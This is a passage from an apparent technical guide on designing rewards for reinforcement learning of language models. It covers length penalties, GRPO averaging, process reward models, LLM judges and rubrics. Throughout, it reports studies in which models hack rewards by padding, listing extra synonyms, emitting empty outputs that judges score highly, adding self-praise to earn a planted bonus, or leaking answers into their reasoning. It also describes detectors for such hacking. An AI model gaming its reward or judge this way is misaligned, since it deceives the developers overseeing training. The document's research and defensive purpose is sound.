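At the start of training, with α = 1 and half the group correct, a concise correct answer (c = 0.9) gets a reward of 3.38 and a wordy correct answer (c = 0.3) gets 1.79. A wrong answer gets 0, however short it is.

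When Wang and colleagues replaced the multiplication with an ordinary weighted sum, the correctness reward on held-out problems fell by 9.8 percent, which supports the second change. They didn't test a plain token count in the same formula, so they haven't shown that the trained model was necessary. The accuracy gain over plain GRPO is also less solid than the average suggests, because it comes from GPQA and from five more solved problems out of 40 on AMC 2023, while scores on MATH-500 and another olympiad test fell slightly. The firmer result is that Qwen2.5-7B's outputs became 20 percent shorter without collapsing.

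### Shortcuts on other tasks

Training with a length term can leave accuracy intact on the trained task and still make a model less careful on others. In early 2026, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B on maths with Arora and Zanette's reward, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 held up. They then gave it a text of about 2,500 tokens containing one misspelling, "independant", and asked how many spelling errors there were. Before training, the model recited the text word by word and was right 94 percent of the time. After 100 steps with α = 0.4, its accuracy fell to 84 percent. In half of its wrong answers, it had checked whole paragraphs at once and reported no errors.

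With 100 attempts per model, the ten-point drop is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is probably real for this text. The test used only one text with one misspelling. The baseline is the model before any reinforcement learning, so the length penalty may not be the only cause of the drop. The paragraph method accounts for about eight of the 100 answers.

The same researchers tested a more heavily compressed version on code, asking it to turn one method of a class into a standalone function and return the whole program. On two of the tasks, it often made the change correctly but stopped before copying the remaining methods. Performance recovered when the researchers reordered the code so that a later method also needed editing. The model was leaving out text it only had to copy, which is a milder fault than skipping the edit, but the returned program was still incomplete.

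For spelling, asking the model to go step by step brought back the word-by-word method, but this fix depends on the user knowing to ask. A more reliable precaution is to include some training tasks that can only be solved by going through all the material, since a maths reward does not favour checking a document thoroughly. The way the code measures length can also encourage shortcuts, as when one model whose output was measured by word count switched to Chinese.

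### Padding and repetition

Rewards for length, such as the cosine reward's higher score for long wrong answers, cause models to pad their answers with repetition, because that is the easiest way to write more. Yeo and colleagues needed a repetition penalty to counter this.

Such a penalty usually counts word sequences that have already appeared. With sequences of three words, for example:

```
repetition = 1 − distinct sequences / all sequences
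```

If an output repeats "so x is 4" three times, its 12 words form ten three-word sequences, of which only four are distinct, so the repetition score is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The reward function multiplies this score by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The penalty catches loops but misses paraphrase, and it can penalise legitimate maths, where the same expression recurs from line to line. Using longer sequences reduces false alarms, as does setting the threshold from a sample of good solutions.

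Padding that isn't repetitive needs a different repair. It often comes from a trained reward model that prefers long answers, even though the developer never asked for length. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on everyday requests with such a model and compared plain GRPO with their own method, which scales the reward down as length grows:

| Training | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
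|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6, 1,139 tokens | 40.1, 737 tokens |
| Plain GRPO | 85.8, 2,374 tokens | 33.9, 1,993 tokens |
| Rescaled reward | 85.9, 1,377 tokens | 44.1, 859 tokens |

Both tests use a judge model to compare answers. On Arena-Hard-Auto, which the researchers ran without correcting for length, plain GRPO seems to improve the model greatly. On AlpacaEval, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, the same model scores worse than before training. The rescaled reward improved both scores with little extra text. With Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO doubled the length of answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, but the model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score still rose by 3.3 points, so padding doesn't always cancel out the improvement.

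### Scores that pay for longer lists

A gap in the correctness score can also reward length. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to watch a video and list the emotions a person shows, using any words. The score groups related words with an emotion wheel, a chart of emotions arranged by similarity, and ignores synonyms. The model learned to write long lists because an extra synonym didn't lower the score and an extra emotion might match one of the true labels.

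Lian and colleagues multiply the score by a factor that shrinks once the list is longer than the true one. They tried three versions. Here m is the number of words the model lists and k the number of true labels, and the last column is the factor for six words when three are true:

| Factor when m > k | Average score over three runs | Factor for m = 6, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / (m − k + 1) | 67.74 | 0.25 |
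| k / m | 68.05 | 0.50 |
| log k / log m | 68.00 | 0.61 |

All three length terms stopped the overlong lists. The strictest, in the first row, also made the reward deteriorate during training, so the researchers prefer the other two. The third is supposed to be the mildest, but if there is only one true label, log k is 0 and any list of two or more words scores nothing. This makes the second the safest choice.

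A single run without a factor scored 68.39, slightly above all of these. That doesn't show that the factors made the model worse at recognising emotions, because the test uses the same emotion-wheel score as the reward, so a long list raises the test score as well as the reward.

The same thing can happen with any score that rewards correct items without penalizing wrong ones, such as a score for finding bugs in code or citing relevant documents. A token penalty can reduce the problem, but it also discourages explanation. Counting the listed items, as Lian and colleagues do, or deducting points for wrong ones addresses the cause.

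### Drift without a length term

Even a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one can change how long outputs are, because of how the training loss averages over tokens. In the version of GRPO that Peng and colleagues set out, the algorithm divides each rollout's update by the rollout's own length. A long rollout therefore spreads its advantage thinly over many tokens. The table applies this to the earlier group of two correct and two wrong answers, and multiplies the results by 1,000 to make them readable:

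| Rollout | Advantage | Per token, divided by own length | Per token, divided by 1,000 for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 400 tokens | +0.87 | +2.17 | +0.87 |
| Correct, 1,200 tokens | +0.87 | +0.72 | +0.87 |
| Wrong, 300 tokens | −0.87 | −2.89 | −0.87 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.87 | −0.43 | −0.87 |

Dividing by length favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones. Each token of the 2,000-token failure receives only 15 percent of the penalty that each token of the 300-token failure receives. On problems that the model mostly gets wrong, outputs can therefore grow longer without getting better. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 correction to the algorithm, removes the division by length, as in the last column, and also the division by the standard deviation.

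A length term that applies only to correct answers doesn't fix this, because it doesn't change the reward for wrong ones. Published versions of GRPO differ in how they average, so the developer has to check which average the training code uses. The version Li and colleagues give doesn't divide by each rollout's length.

Their results also suggest that the averaging isn't the only source of drift. Plain GRPO with no length term lengthened DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's outputs on MATH-500 from 5,399 to 7,138 tokens and raised accuracy by 1.7 points. On AIME 2024, the same training shortened outputs from 16,531 to 13,054 tokens and raised accuracy by 9.6 points. Longer outputs during training are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to reason more carefully.

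### Penalizing only what comes after the answer

Most length terms treat every token alike. In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) penalize only the reasoning after the final answer first appears. They call that point the anchor and the text after it the answer-stable tail. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the tail made up about 40 percent of the reasoning, whether the answer was right or wrong. On MATH-500, the first complete answer matched the final one 95.8 percent of the time, so the checking in between rarely changed the answer.

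To find the anchor, their code looks for the first sentence that contains the final answer and either sounds like a conclusion or comes just before a sentence that starts checking. The reward is then

```
reward = 1 − β × tail length   if correct
       = 0                     if wrong
```

Tails averaged about 1,400 tokens early on. With β = 0.0002, the setting for the smaller model, a tail of that length reduces the reward for a correct answer to 0.72. The setting for the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.0005, which reduces the reward to 0.30. At that setting, any correct answer with a tail of more than 2,000 tokens scores below a wrong one.

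The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model had the smallest tails of the six models Chang and colleagues compared, at 14 percent of the reasoning, compared with 20 to 28 percent for the other five, which were trained with penalties on total length. Its outputs were 53 percent shorter than the original model's, and its average accuracy over five tests rose by about seven points.

A model could escape the penalty in two ways. It could state its first answer in a form the code doesn't recognise, because when the code finds no anchor, it treats the tail as empty and deducts nothing. It could also do all its checking before writing the answer down. Chang and colleagues don't report either behaviour, but both would make the measured tail shorter, so they would show up in total length but not in average tail length alone.

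### Rescaling the reward

Li and colleagues' method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, leaves the location of the waste to the model and changes how length enters the reward:

```
reward = task reward / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)
```

With α = 0.33, their setting for maths, the correct answers of 400 and 1,200 tokens get rewards of 0.88 and 0.71, and advantages of +1.04 and +0.67. Both wrong answers get an advantage of −0.86. Dividing by the average length avoids the oversensitivity on easy problems, because the average doesn't shrink towards zero when the answers become similar in length.

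For right-or-wrong scores, rescaling the reward has the same effect as penalizing length only in correct answers. The two methods differ when a reward model gives scores in between. A developer who wants to penalize length only in good answers must then choose a threshold for "good". Li and colleagues tried several thresholds, and every one produced lower scores than plain GRPO and answers shorter than the original model's. Rescaling needs no threshold because the length effect shrinks as the score falls.

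They choose α using a short trial run, in which they check how often an answer with the top score and average length keeps an advantage of at least zero. They take the largest α for which this holds at least 99.9 percent of the time. The check fails whenever all the answers in a group have the top score but differ in length, so they drop those groups from training.

On a 7-billion-parameter model, the method scored 60.1 percent on AIME 2024 using 7,923 tokens, while plain GRPO trained on the same data scored 57.1 percent using 11,079. On MATH-500, it scored 1.9 points higher than GRPO with about a third of the tokens. It scored 0.8 points lower than GRPO on one of the coding tests, so the researchers slightly overstate the result when they call it "lossless".

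### Does the form of the penalty matter?

*DLER* (2025) argues that most of the effort put into refining length penalties is misplaced. It attributes the accuracy that other methods lose more to poor optimisation, such as noisy advantage estimates, than to crude penalties. Its own penalty simply truncates responses at a fixed length.

Chang and colleagues' own results give this some support. When they tested published models with a limit of 8,192 tokens, the DLER models scored higher than theirs at both sizes, with responses of similar length. They also found that their penalty worked much faster with *DAPO*'s training recipe than with GRPO. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO needed 250 steps to match the accuracy that DAPO reached in 50, and 600 steps to match its brevity at the higher β. One reason is that dividing by the standard deviation cancels β in groups where every answer is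 correct, and DAPO skips those groups. But Chang and colleagues attribute most of DAPO's speed to its soft penalty near the length limit. That penalty is also a length term, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of optimisation from the effect of the penalty.

Li and colleagues held the optimiser fixed and varied the penalty. On AIME 2024, truncation at 4,000 tokens gave 32.5 percent and truncation at 8,000 gave 34.8, compared with 41.0 for plain GRPO and 44.0 for rescaling. With ordinary GRPO, the form of the penalty matters a lot. None of these comparisons combined the rescaled reward with DLER's optimisation, which would settle how much each contributes.

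The two teams also reach opposite verdicts on DLER itself, because they tested it with different output limits. These are the results for 7-billion-parameter models on AIME 2024:

| Model | Limit of 8,192 tokens | Limit of 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) | 37.7%, 6,707 tokens | 52.4%, 13,213 tokens |
| DLER | 51.3%, 3,209 tokens | 49.5%, 3,272 tokens |
| Chang and colleagues | 44.0%, 3,051 tokens | not tested |
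| Li and colleagues | not tested | 60.1%, 7,923 tokens |

DLER's scores hardly change between the short and long output limits, because its outputs fit within both. The original model scores almost 15 points higher with the long limit. Much of DLER's large lead under the short limit therefore comes from finishing before the cutoff rather than from better reasoning. With the long limit, DLER scores about three points below the original and uses a quarter of the tokens. The smaller DLER model stayed ahead of its original with both limits, so the cutoff doesn't fully explain the accuracy gain at that size.

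A developer who will run the model with a tight length limit should test it with that limit, because the model will have to finish within it. But testing whether a length term has damaged the reasoning requires a limit high enough that the untrained model rarely reaches it.

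## Scoring the quality of the reasoning

Format checks and length terms don't measure whether the reasoning is sound. A correctness reward does so only indirectly, because it gives every step of an output the same score. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) judges each step separately in 1,000 maths solutions from Qwen3-8B to estimate how often that score is wrong for a single step. In solutions with a right answer, 350 of 1,928 steps (18 percent) were wrong, but training would reinforce them. In solutions with a wrong answer, half the steps were correct, and training would discourage them along with the rest.

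A quality score is meant to separate sound traces from unsound ones (a trace is the reasoning text of one rollout). The methods that use the least compute count words, and those that use the most run other models several times on every trace. Methods that use more compute come closer to measuring sound reasoning, but models can exploit them too.

### Counting step words

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives sample code that adds 0.2 to the reward if an output contains "Step" or "Therefore", 0.3 if the code can find a final answer, and 1 if that answer is correct. Every correct output therefore scores at least 1.3 and every wrong one at most 0.5, so the keywords can't outweigh correctness. But in a group where every answer is wrong, the keywords can still determine which outputs training reinforces.

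*CLR-voyance* (2026), which trains models for clinical decisions in hospitals, describes a graded version:

```
step reward = min(1, k / 3)
```

Here k is the number of step markers inside the think block, such as "Step 1:", bullet points, numbered lists and transition words. Suppose the question is 17 × 6, and "first", "next" and "finally" count as transition words:

- "First, I look at the problem. Next, I think about it. Finally, I get 102." This scores 1.
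- "17 × 6 = 60 + 42 = 102." This scores 0.

The formula gives full marks to the trace with no working. Its cap limits the problem, because a fourth marker adds no reward and the term cancels out once every rollout has three. *CLR-voyance* treats this reward as optional and leaves it out of the standard reward for its two Qwen models.

Word counts are safer as measurements than as rewards. DeepSeek asked three experts for words that indicate reflection, such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake", and counted them during R1-Zero's training without rewarding them. Their frequency rose five- to sevenfold, which *DeepSeek-R1* presents as a sign of growing skill. Mellum2's developers penalised "wait" as a sign of waste. Both teams could be right about their own models, since a word count doesn't show whether a check was useful.

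### Rewarding a single language

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. To prevent this in R1, DeepSeek added a language consistency reward:

```
language reward = words in the target language / all words
```

DeepSeek applied the formula only to the chain of thought and added the result directly to the rest of the reward, for both reasoning tasks and other tasks. A chain with 150 English words and 50 Chinese ones scores 0.75 if the target is English. Translating the Chinese words raises the score to 1. Adding 200 words of English filler instead raises it to 0.875, so padding can partly game the formula. Fluent nonsense in English also scores 1, because the formula measures readability rather than soundness.

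DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, which increasingly mixed languages during training without it. The reward kept language consistency stable and maths performance about the same, but coding performance fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted that loss because people prefer readable output.

The comparison doesn't show why coding performance fell. Mixed-language reasoning may have worked slightly better, or the extra term may have diluted the correctness signal. The second explanation is plausible under GRPO, which magnifies small differences in language score when every answer in a group is correct, as it does with length.

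### Trained models that score each step

A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a solution. According to *Reward Under Attack* (2026), scoring each step assigns credit more precisely than scoring only the outcome, but researchers have studied the weaknesses of these models much less than those of models that score outcomes. They are also expensive to train. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that they need a correctness label for every step, so a ten-step solution needs ten labels instead of one.

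The developer then has to combine the step scores into a reward. Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. The model could add two trivial steps that score 1 each, such as restating the question, or merge everything into one long step that scores 0.8:

| Way of combining the scores | Three steps | Two trivial steps added | One long step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.40 | 4.40 | 0.80 |
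| Average | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Lowest | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.80 |

Summing or averaging step scores rewards padding, while using the lowest score or the product rewards merging steps. The survey reports that process reward models are prone to rewarding padding, which models exploit by writing more.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found cruder exploits. It compared process reward models trained with and without human-style step labels, and language models learned to exploit both. Some empty or nonsensical outputs got high scores. The exploits appeared substantially later with the unsupervised version, and the language model trained with it stayed closer to its starting point. In another run, with Qwen2.5-7B, the trivial outputs disappeared, but the model learned to put its whole solution into one long step, which a check for empty outputs would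 have missed.

For this reason, DeepSeek avoided trained reward models on reasoning tasks, whether they scored steps or outcomes. The survey, however, rates outcome reward models as the most resistant to hacking because they are grounded in known answers. Those answers supply the training labels, but the trained network can still score an unfamiliar output incorrectly. A rule that compares the answer with a reference doesn't have this weakness.

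DeepSeek saw reward hacking when it used a trained model to score helpfulness. It had trained that model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, with the order shuffled so that position wouldn't matter, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. It also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. Even so, the helpfulness reward kept rising during training while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

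The reward model scored only the final summary of each response, so its errors harmed a skill it never scored. This is only indirect evidence about process reward models, because the model scored helpfulness on everyday requests. But it shows that removing known biases from the training data isn't enough.

*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) scores steps without a trained reward model. The method measures the model's average accuracy when answering from each point in the solution, and rewards each step by the change in accuracy. A step that raises accuracy from 0.25 to 0.75 earns +0.5, and if the next step lowers it to 0.5, that step earns −0.25.

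Many steps don't change accuracy and would earn nothing, so the method gives them a discounted share of the next non-zero reward. The score depends on known answers, so polished wording doesn't raise it. However, the method is compute-intensive and noisy. If a developer estimated accuracy from eight attempts at each point, a ten-step solution would need about 80 extra attempts. Even then, when accuracy is near one half, the difference between two neighbouring points would have a standard error of about 0.25, which is as large as many of the real changes.

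### One score from an LLM judge

Prompting a general language model to act as a judge avoids collecting step labels. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used such a judge to train a vision-language model on questions with false premises, such as what the dog in a photo is doing when the photo contains no dog. The model receives rewards for the format and the answer, plus a reward or penalty for its reasoning. The judge sets this last part by scoring the text inside the think tags for coherence, relevance and whether the steps support the answer.

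None of those criteria compares the reasoning with the photo. A coherent description of a dog that isn't in the photo could meet all of them, so the score relies on the answer reward to penalize the error.

The trained model recognised premises correctly on 79.5 percent of the questions, up from 75.9 percent before training. Li and colleagues had also fine-tuned it on worked examples from the same dataset, and they didn't train a version without the judge, so the judge's contribution is unknown.

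A less obvious but common problem with a single score is that the judge gives nearly every trace the same mark. A reward term that is equal across a group cancels out, so the developer pays for judgements that have no effect on training.

Small random differences in the judge's scores make the problem worse. Suppose all the traces are equally sound, but the judge randomly gives 0.8 to nine out of ten and 0.7 to the rest. About a third of all-correct groups of four then contain at least one 0.7. If there is only one, that trace has an advantage of −1.5 and the others have +0.5 each, so training discourages it even though its reasoning is as sound as theirs.

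A judge's usefulness therefore depends much less on its average score than on how much its scores vary within a group, and whether that variation exceeds the variation between repeated scores for the same trace. A developer can check both kinds of variation on a few dozen groups before training.

Another useful test is to damage some good traces on purpose and see whether their scores drop. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, built 6,000 sets of traces this way, each with a good trace and several damaged ones for the same problem. They introduced wrong operations, dropped cases and unsupported jumps in maths, and off-by-one errors and missing edge cases in code. They used the sets to train a reward model, but the same damage would also reveal a judge that responds only to fluent writing.

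### Problem-specific checkpoints

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRubric*, argue that a single overall score is too coarse and prone to bias. They give the judge a rubric for each problem, made up of checkpoints that a sound solution should contain. The quality score is the share of checkpoints the trace meets:

```
quality = checkpoints met / all checkpoints
reward  = λ × correctness + (1 − λ) × quality
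```

To write the rubrics, the method samples several solutions to each problem from the model itself and keeps the ones with the right answer. A language model then lists the steps those solutions share, leaving out steps that appear in only a few because they are more likely to be mistakes or detours. The method needs neither human annotators nor a stronger model, but it produced rubrics for only 67 percent of 38,870 problems. The rest presumably had too few correct solutions to compare.

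One of their examples shows how this works. A telescopic door consists of a row of identical rhombuses with sides of 0.4 and an angle of 60 degrees. The extended door is 8.0 wide, and the question is how many rhombuses it contains. Two traces reach the right answer, 20:

- The direct trace uses the angle to show that each rhombus is 0.4 wide, writes 8.0 = n × 0.4 and solves for n.
- The wandering trace divides 8.0 by 0.4 to get 20 sides, halves that to get 10 rhombuses, adds 1 to get 11, and then announces without explanation that the correct number is 20.

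Here is an illustrative rubric, with both traces scored against it:

| Checkpoint | Direct trace | Wandering trace |
|---|---|---|
| The 60-degree angle makes each rhombus 0.4 wide | Met | Not met |
| The full width is the number of rhombuses times the width of one | Met | Met only on a lenient reading |
| Solving 8.0 = n × 0.4 gives 20 rhombuses | Met | Met only on a lenient reading |
| Quality score | 1 | 0, or 0.67 if lenient |

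The wandering trace does divide the right numbers, but it counts sides, and its final 20 doesn't follow from anything. Now put both traces in a group with two wrong answers that meet no checkpoints, and set λ to 0.5:

| Reward | Direct | Wandering | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +0.87 | +0.87 | −0.87 |
| With a strict judge | +1.31 | +0.26 | −0.78 |
| With a lenient judge | +1.01 | +0.70 | −0.86 |

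The strict judge removes most of the reinforcement for the wandering trace, while the lenient one removes about a fifth. This formula would also give points to a wrong answer that met some checkpoints. Multiplying quality by correctness would prevent that.

*AutoRubric* uses gpt-oss-20b as a judge to compare the trace with the checkpoints. The judge doesn't need to see the image, which saves compute. The checkpoints can contain facts from the image, so the judge can catch invented details more easily than with general criteria.

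Jia and colleagues report that the trained model's reasoning was more consistent with its answers, and that problem-specific rubrics worked better than general criteria. They measure consistency by counting correct answers that contradict the reasoning before them. These answers made up 3.8 points of the 49.0 percent average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, their starting model, and 2.7 points of the 50.6 percent for MM-Eureka, another model trained with rewards for verified answers. Rewarding only answers can reinforce contradictory reasoning, but on this evidence it doesn't always make such reasoning more common.

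The method for writing rubrics has two weaknesses. The rubric may require a step that appears in most correct solutions only because the model habitually includes it, like Qwen2.5-Math-7B's Python programs. Valid solutions that take an unusual approach also lose marks.

Checkpoints also don't penalise a trace for including steps it should have left out. If the wandering trace had copied the direct trace's three steps before continuing to 10 and 11, it would have scored 1. A rubric can discourage this by giving credit for avoiding an undesirable feature, such as changing the result without explanation. With equal weights, the direct trace would still score 1 and the extended wandering trace would score 0.75.

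### How models exploit a judge's mistakes

Two studies from 2026 examined the effects of continued training against rubrics like these. Both scored whole responses to open questions, such as requests for medical advice, but a judge that checks reasoning against a rubric can make the same mistakes.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then had a panel of three frontier models check the same responses against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria for which the training judge had newly started giving credit, and counted how many of those credits the whole panel rejected:

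| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76–83% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A judge that agrees with the panel four times out of five can still be too inaccurate for training, because training keeps selecting responses that the judge scores highly, and exploiting its mistakes is among the easiest ways to raise the score. By the end of training, most of what the weak judge newly credited was wrong. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

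These rates are probably too low, because all three panel members had to reject a credit before it counted as wrong. The panel can also make mistakes, though its agreement with human graders was within the range found between humans.

The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36 percent of cases, the response met only part of a criterion that required several things. In 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the response merely implied or left out. In the remaining 29 percent, the response was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The proportions were similar for both judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should prevent many mistakes of the first kind.

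A stronger judge doesn't make up for a bad rubric. Even with the stronger judge, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who didn't use it preferred the original. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Every criterion in these rubrics rewarded responses for including something. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this encouraged longer responses with more claims, though their evidence is correlational.

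### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows the true quality of a response, so it is hard to tell when hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias to the reward:

```
training reward = clean judge's score + 0.5 × bonus
```

The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried four features: favoured words, a reassuring tone, praise for the response itself and a fixed layout. They trained Qwen3-4B to earn the bonus for each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions.

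The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The training reward kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. To date the start of the hacking, the researchers looked for the step where two things became true. The average gap between the two scores had to reach about 0.1, and the feature had to appear in roughly 15 to 30 percent of the highest-scoring responses. They varied both thresholds and took the most common result:

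| Dataset and bias | Odds ratio | Start of hacking | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, reassuring tone | 1.02 | step 68 | step 75 |
| HealthBench, favoured words | 0.91 | step 91 | step 86 |
| VerInstruct, favoured words | 1.09 | step 116 | step 132 |
| VerInstruct, fixed layout | 0.86 | step 301 | step 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 | step 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 | step 482 |

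The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with good responses in the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones. Within each dataset, runs with a lower ratio had a later start. This makes sense because training for quality makes any feature that good responses happen to share more common. Six runs are too few to establish a general law, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

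The hacking then spread faster when the feature was easier to produce. When prompted directly, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed layout only 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features, and the layout was also the slowest to spread.

The hacked models did worse on outside tests of the skill they had trained on:

| Training | IFBench, after VerInstruct | HealthBench |
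|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean judge only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for favoured words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for fixed layout | 27.3 | no hacking |
| Bonus for reassuring tone | no hacking | 43.2 |

Self-praise did the most damage, leaving both models well below where they started. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of responses, the self-praising VerInstruct model scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained with the clean judge. The Arena-Hard judge may also favor self-praise, so a developer who evaluates with a similar judge could miss the problem.

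The clean judge is also a language model with its own biases, so its score only approximates true quality. The planted bonus of 0.5 is larger and simpler than most natural biases, so the study is better evidence about how hacking spreads than about how often it happens.

### Finding the start from the logs

Wang and colleagues also built a detector, which is a language model agent that reads the training log. It has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compares early and late responses, generates a hypothesis about what changed, measures how common that feature is at different steps, and narrows down when the feature started to become more common.

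Its estimates, in the last column of the earlier table, were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error comes from the layout run, where the habit spread so gradually that the start could reasonably be anywhere from step 301 to step 443. Claude Code, a general coding agent, had average errors of between 33 and 70 steps, depending on the model it used. A simpler monitor that judged sampled steps one at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and giving it the scores didn't help. Self-praise at the end of a medical answer becomes suspicious when hardly any early responses have it and most late ones do, but it looks harmless in a single answer.

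All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't measure false alarms. The detector also worked backwards from a finished log, which included late responses where the hacking was obvious. Finding where the hacking began helps in choosing which checkpoint to keep, but it is easier than detecting it during training.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They sample responses from the model with the rubric in its prompt, then measure the probability the same model assigns to those responses without the rubric. The gap between the probabilities with and without the rubric shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four of their runs, this signal closely followed the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising to the end or nearly so, so it didn't show when the panel's score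 had peaked.

Other work tries to make the judge harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at every training step, so a model can't rely on a template that fits the whole rubric. The judge scores all rollouts for a prompt with the same reduced rubric, which keeps the comparison within the group fair. Dropping parts of the rubric wouldn't remove a bias like the planted ones, which don't depend on the rubric.

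*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses code to check every criterion that code can check. For the remaining criteria, it shows the judge only the material needed to assess them. *CLR-voyance* gives empty or trivially repetitive outputs a quality score of 0. This is an easy precaution to take with any judge, and a sensible one given that the process reward models rewarded such outputs.

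### Testing the reasoning on another model

All of the judges above score how the reasoning reads. Han and colleagues also test whether the reasoning helps a second model solve the problem. They train one model, the planner, to write only the reasoning. The second model, the executor, reads the problem and the reasoning and writes the final answer or program. The executor doesn't change during training, so any improvement has to come from the planner.

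They run the executor several times with the reasoning and several times without it. The difference in success rate is the uplift. The reward combines it with the executor's result and a quality score from the reward model trained on damaged traces:

```
uplift = success rate with the reasoning − success rate without it
reward = 0.5 × executor's result + 0.5 × quality × uplift
```

Suppose the executor solves a problem 25 percent of the time without help:

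| Reasoning | Quality | Success rate with it | Uplift | Executor's result | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well written and useful | 0.9 | 75% | +0.50 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Badly written but useful | 0.3 | 75% | +0.50 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Well written, no help | 0.9 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Badly written and harmful | 0.3 | 0% | −0.25 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Well written and harmful | 0.9 | 0% | −0.25 | 0 | −0.11 |

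A high quality score raises the reward only when the reasoning helps, and lowers it when the reasoning does harm. That penalty may be sensible, since a convincing mistake is worse than an obvious one. The quality score can't raise the reward on problems that the executor always solves alone, because the uplift can't rise above zero.

Han and colleagues compared this reward with one based only on the executor's result, averaging each score over three runs:

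| Model | Code, executor's result only | Code, full reward | Maths, executor's result only | Maths, full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3% | 54.9% | 64.7% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% | 34.5% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 68.3% | 71.5% | 72.3% |

The full reward did better in every comparison, usually by one to three points. About two fifths of the largest gain, in maths for Qwen2.5-7B, comes from a 21-point jump on a single set of word problems. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the quality score from that of the uplift. Repeated runs also measure success more precisely than one run, which could help even if the quality score were useless.

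The extra precision takes a lot of compute. With eight traces per problem and four runs for each success rate, measuring the uplift takes 36 executor runs per problem, 32 with reasoning and four without.

The planner can also game the uplift by solving the problem itself and writing the answer into the reasoning for the executor to copy. The quality score for code includes a mark for not giving away the solution, but the score for maths doesn't, so a planner can earn the full uplift on maths problems by giving the executor the answer.

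## Combining the scores into one reward

Each rollout ends up with a single advantage, so the scores for correctness, format, length and reasoning have to merge at some point. Most developers use one of four methods, shown here for two scores:

```
weighted sum              reward = w1 × correct + w2 × brief
gating                    the same, but brief counts only if correct = 1
multiplication            reward = correct × brief
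separate normalisation    advantage = w1 × A(correct) + w2 × A(brief)
```

A() is GRPO's advantage formula applied to one score at a time. These are the results for four rollouts when every weight is 1:

| Rollout | Weighted sum | Gating | Multiplication | Separate normalisation (advantage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 2 | 2 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Right but long | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
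| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 |

A weighted sum with equal weights gives a long right answer the same reward as a short wrong one, and normalising each score separately doesn't distinguish them either. Gating scores the right answer higher. Multiplying the scores gives zero if any one of them is zero, so the long right answer scores no better than the wrong ones. Normalising each score separately changes only how the scores are converted into advantages, so a developer can combine it with a gate.

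### Adding first or normalising first

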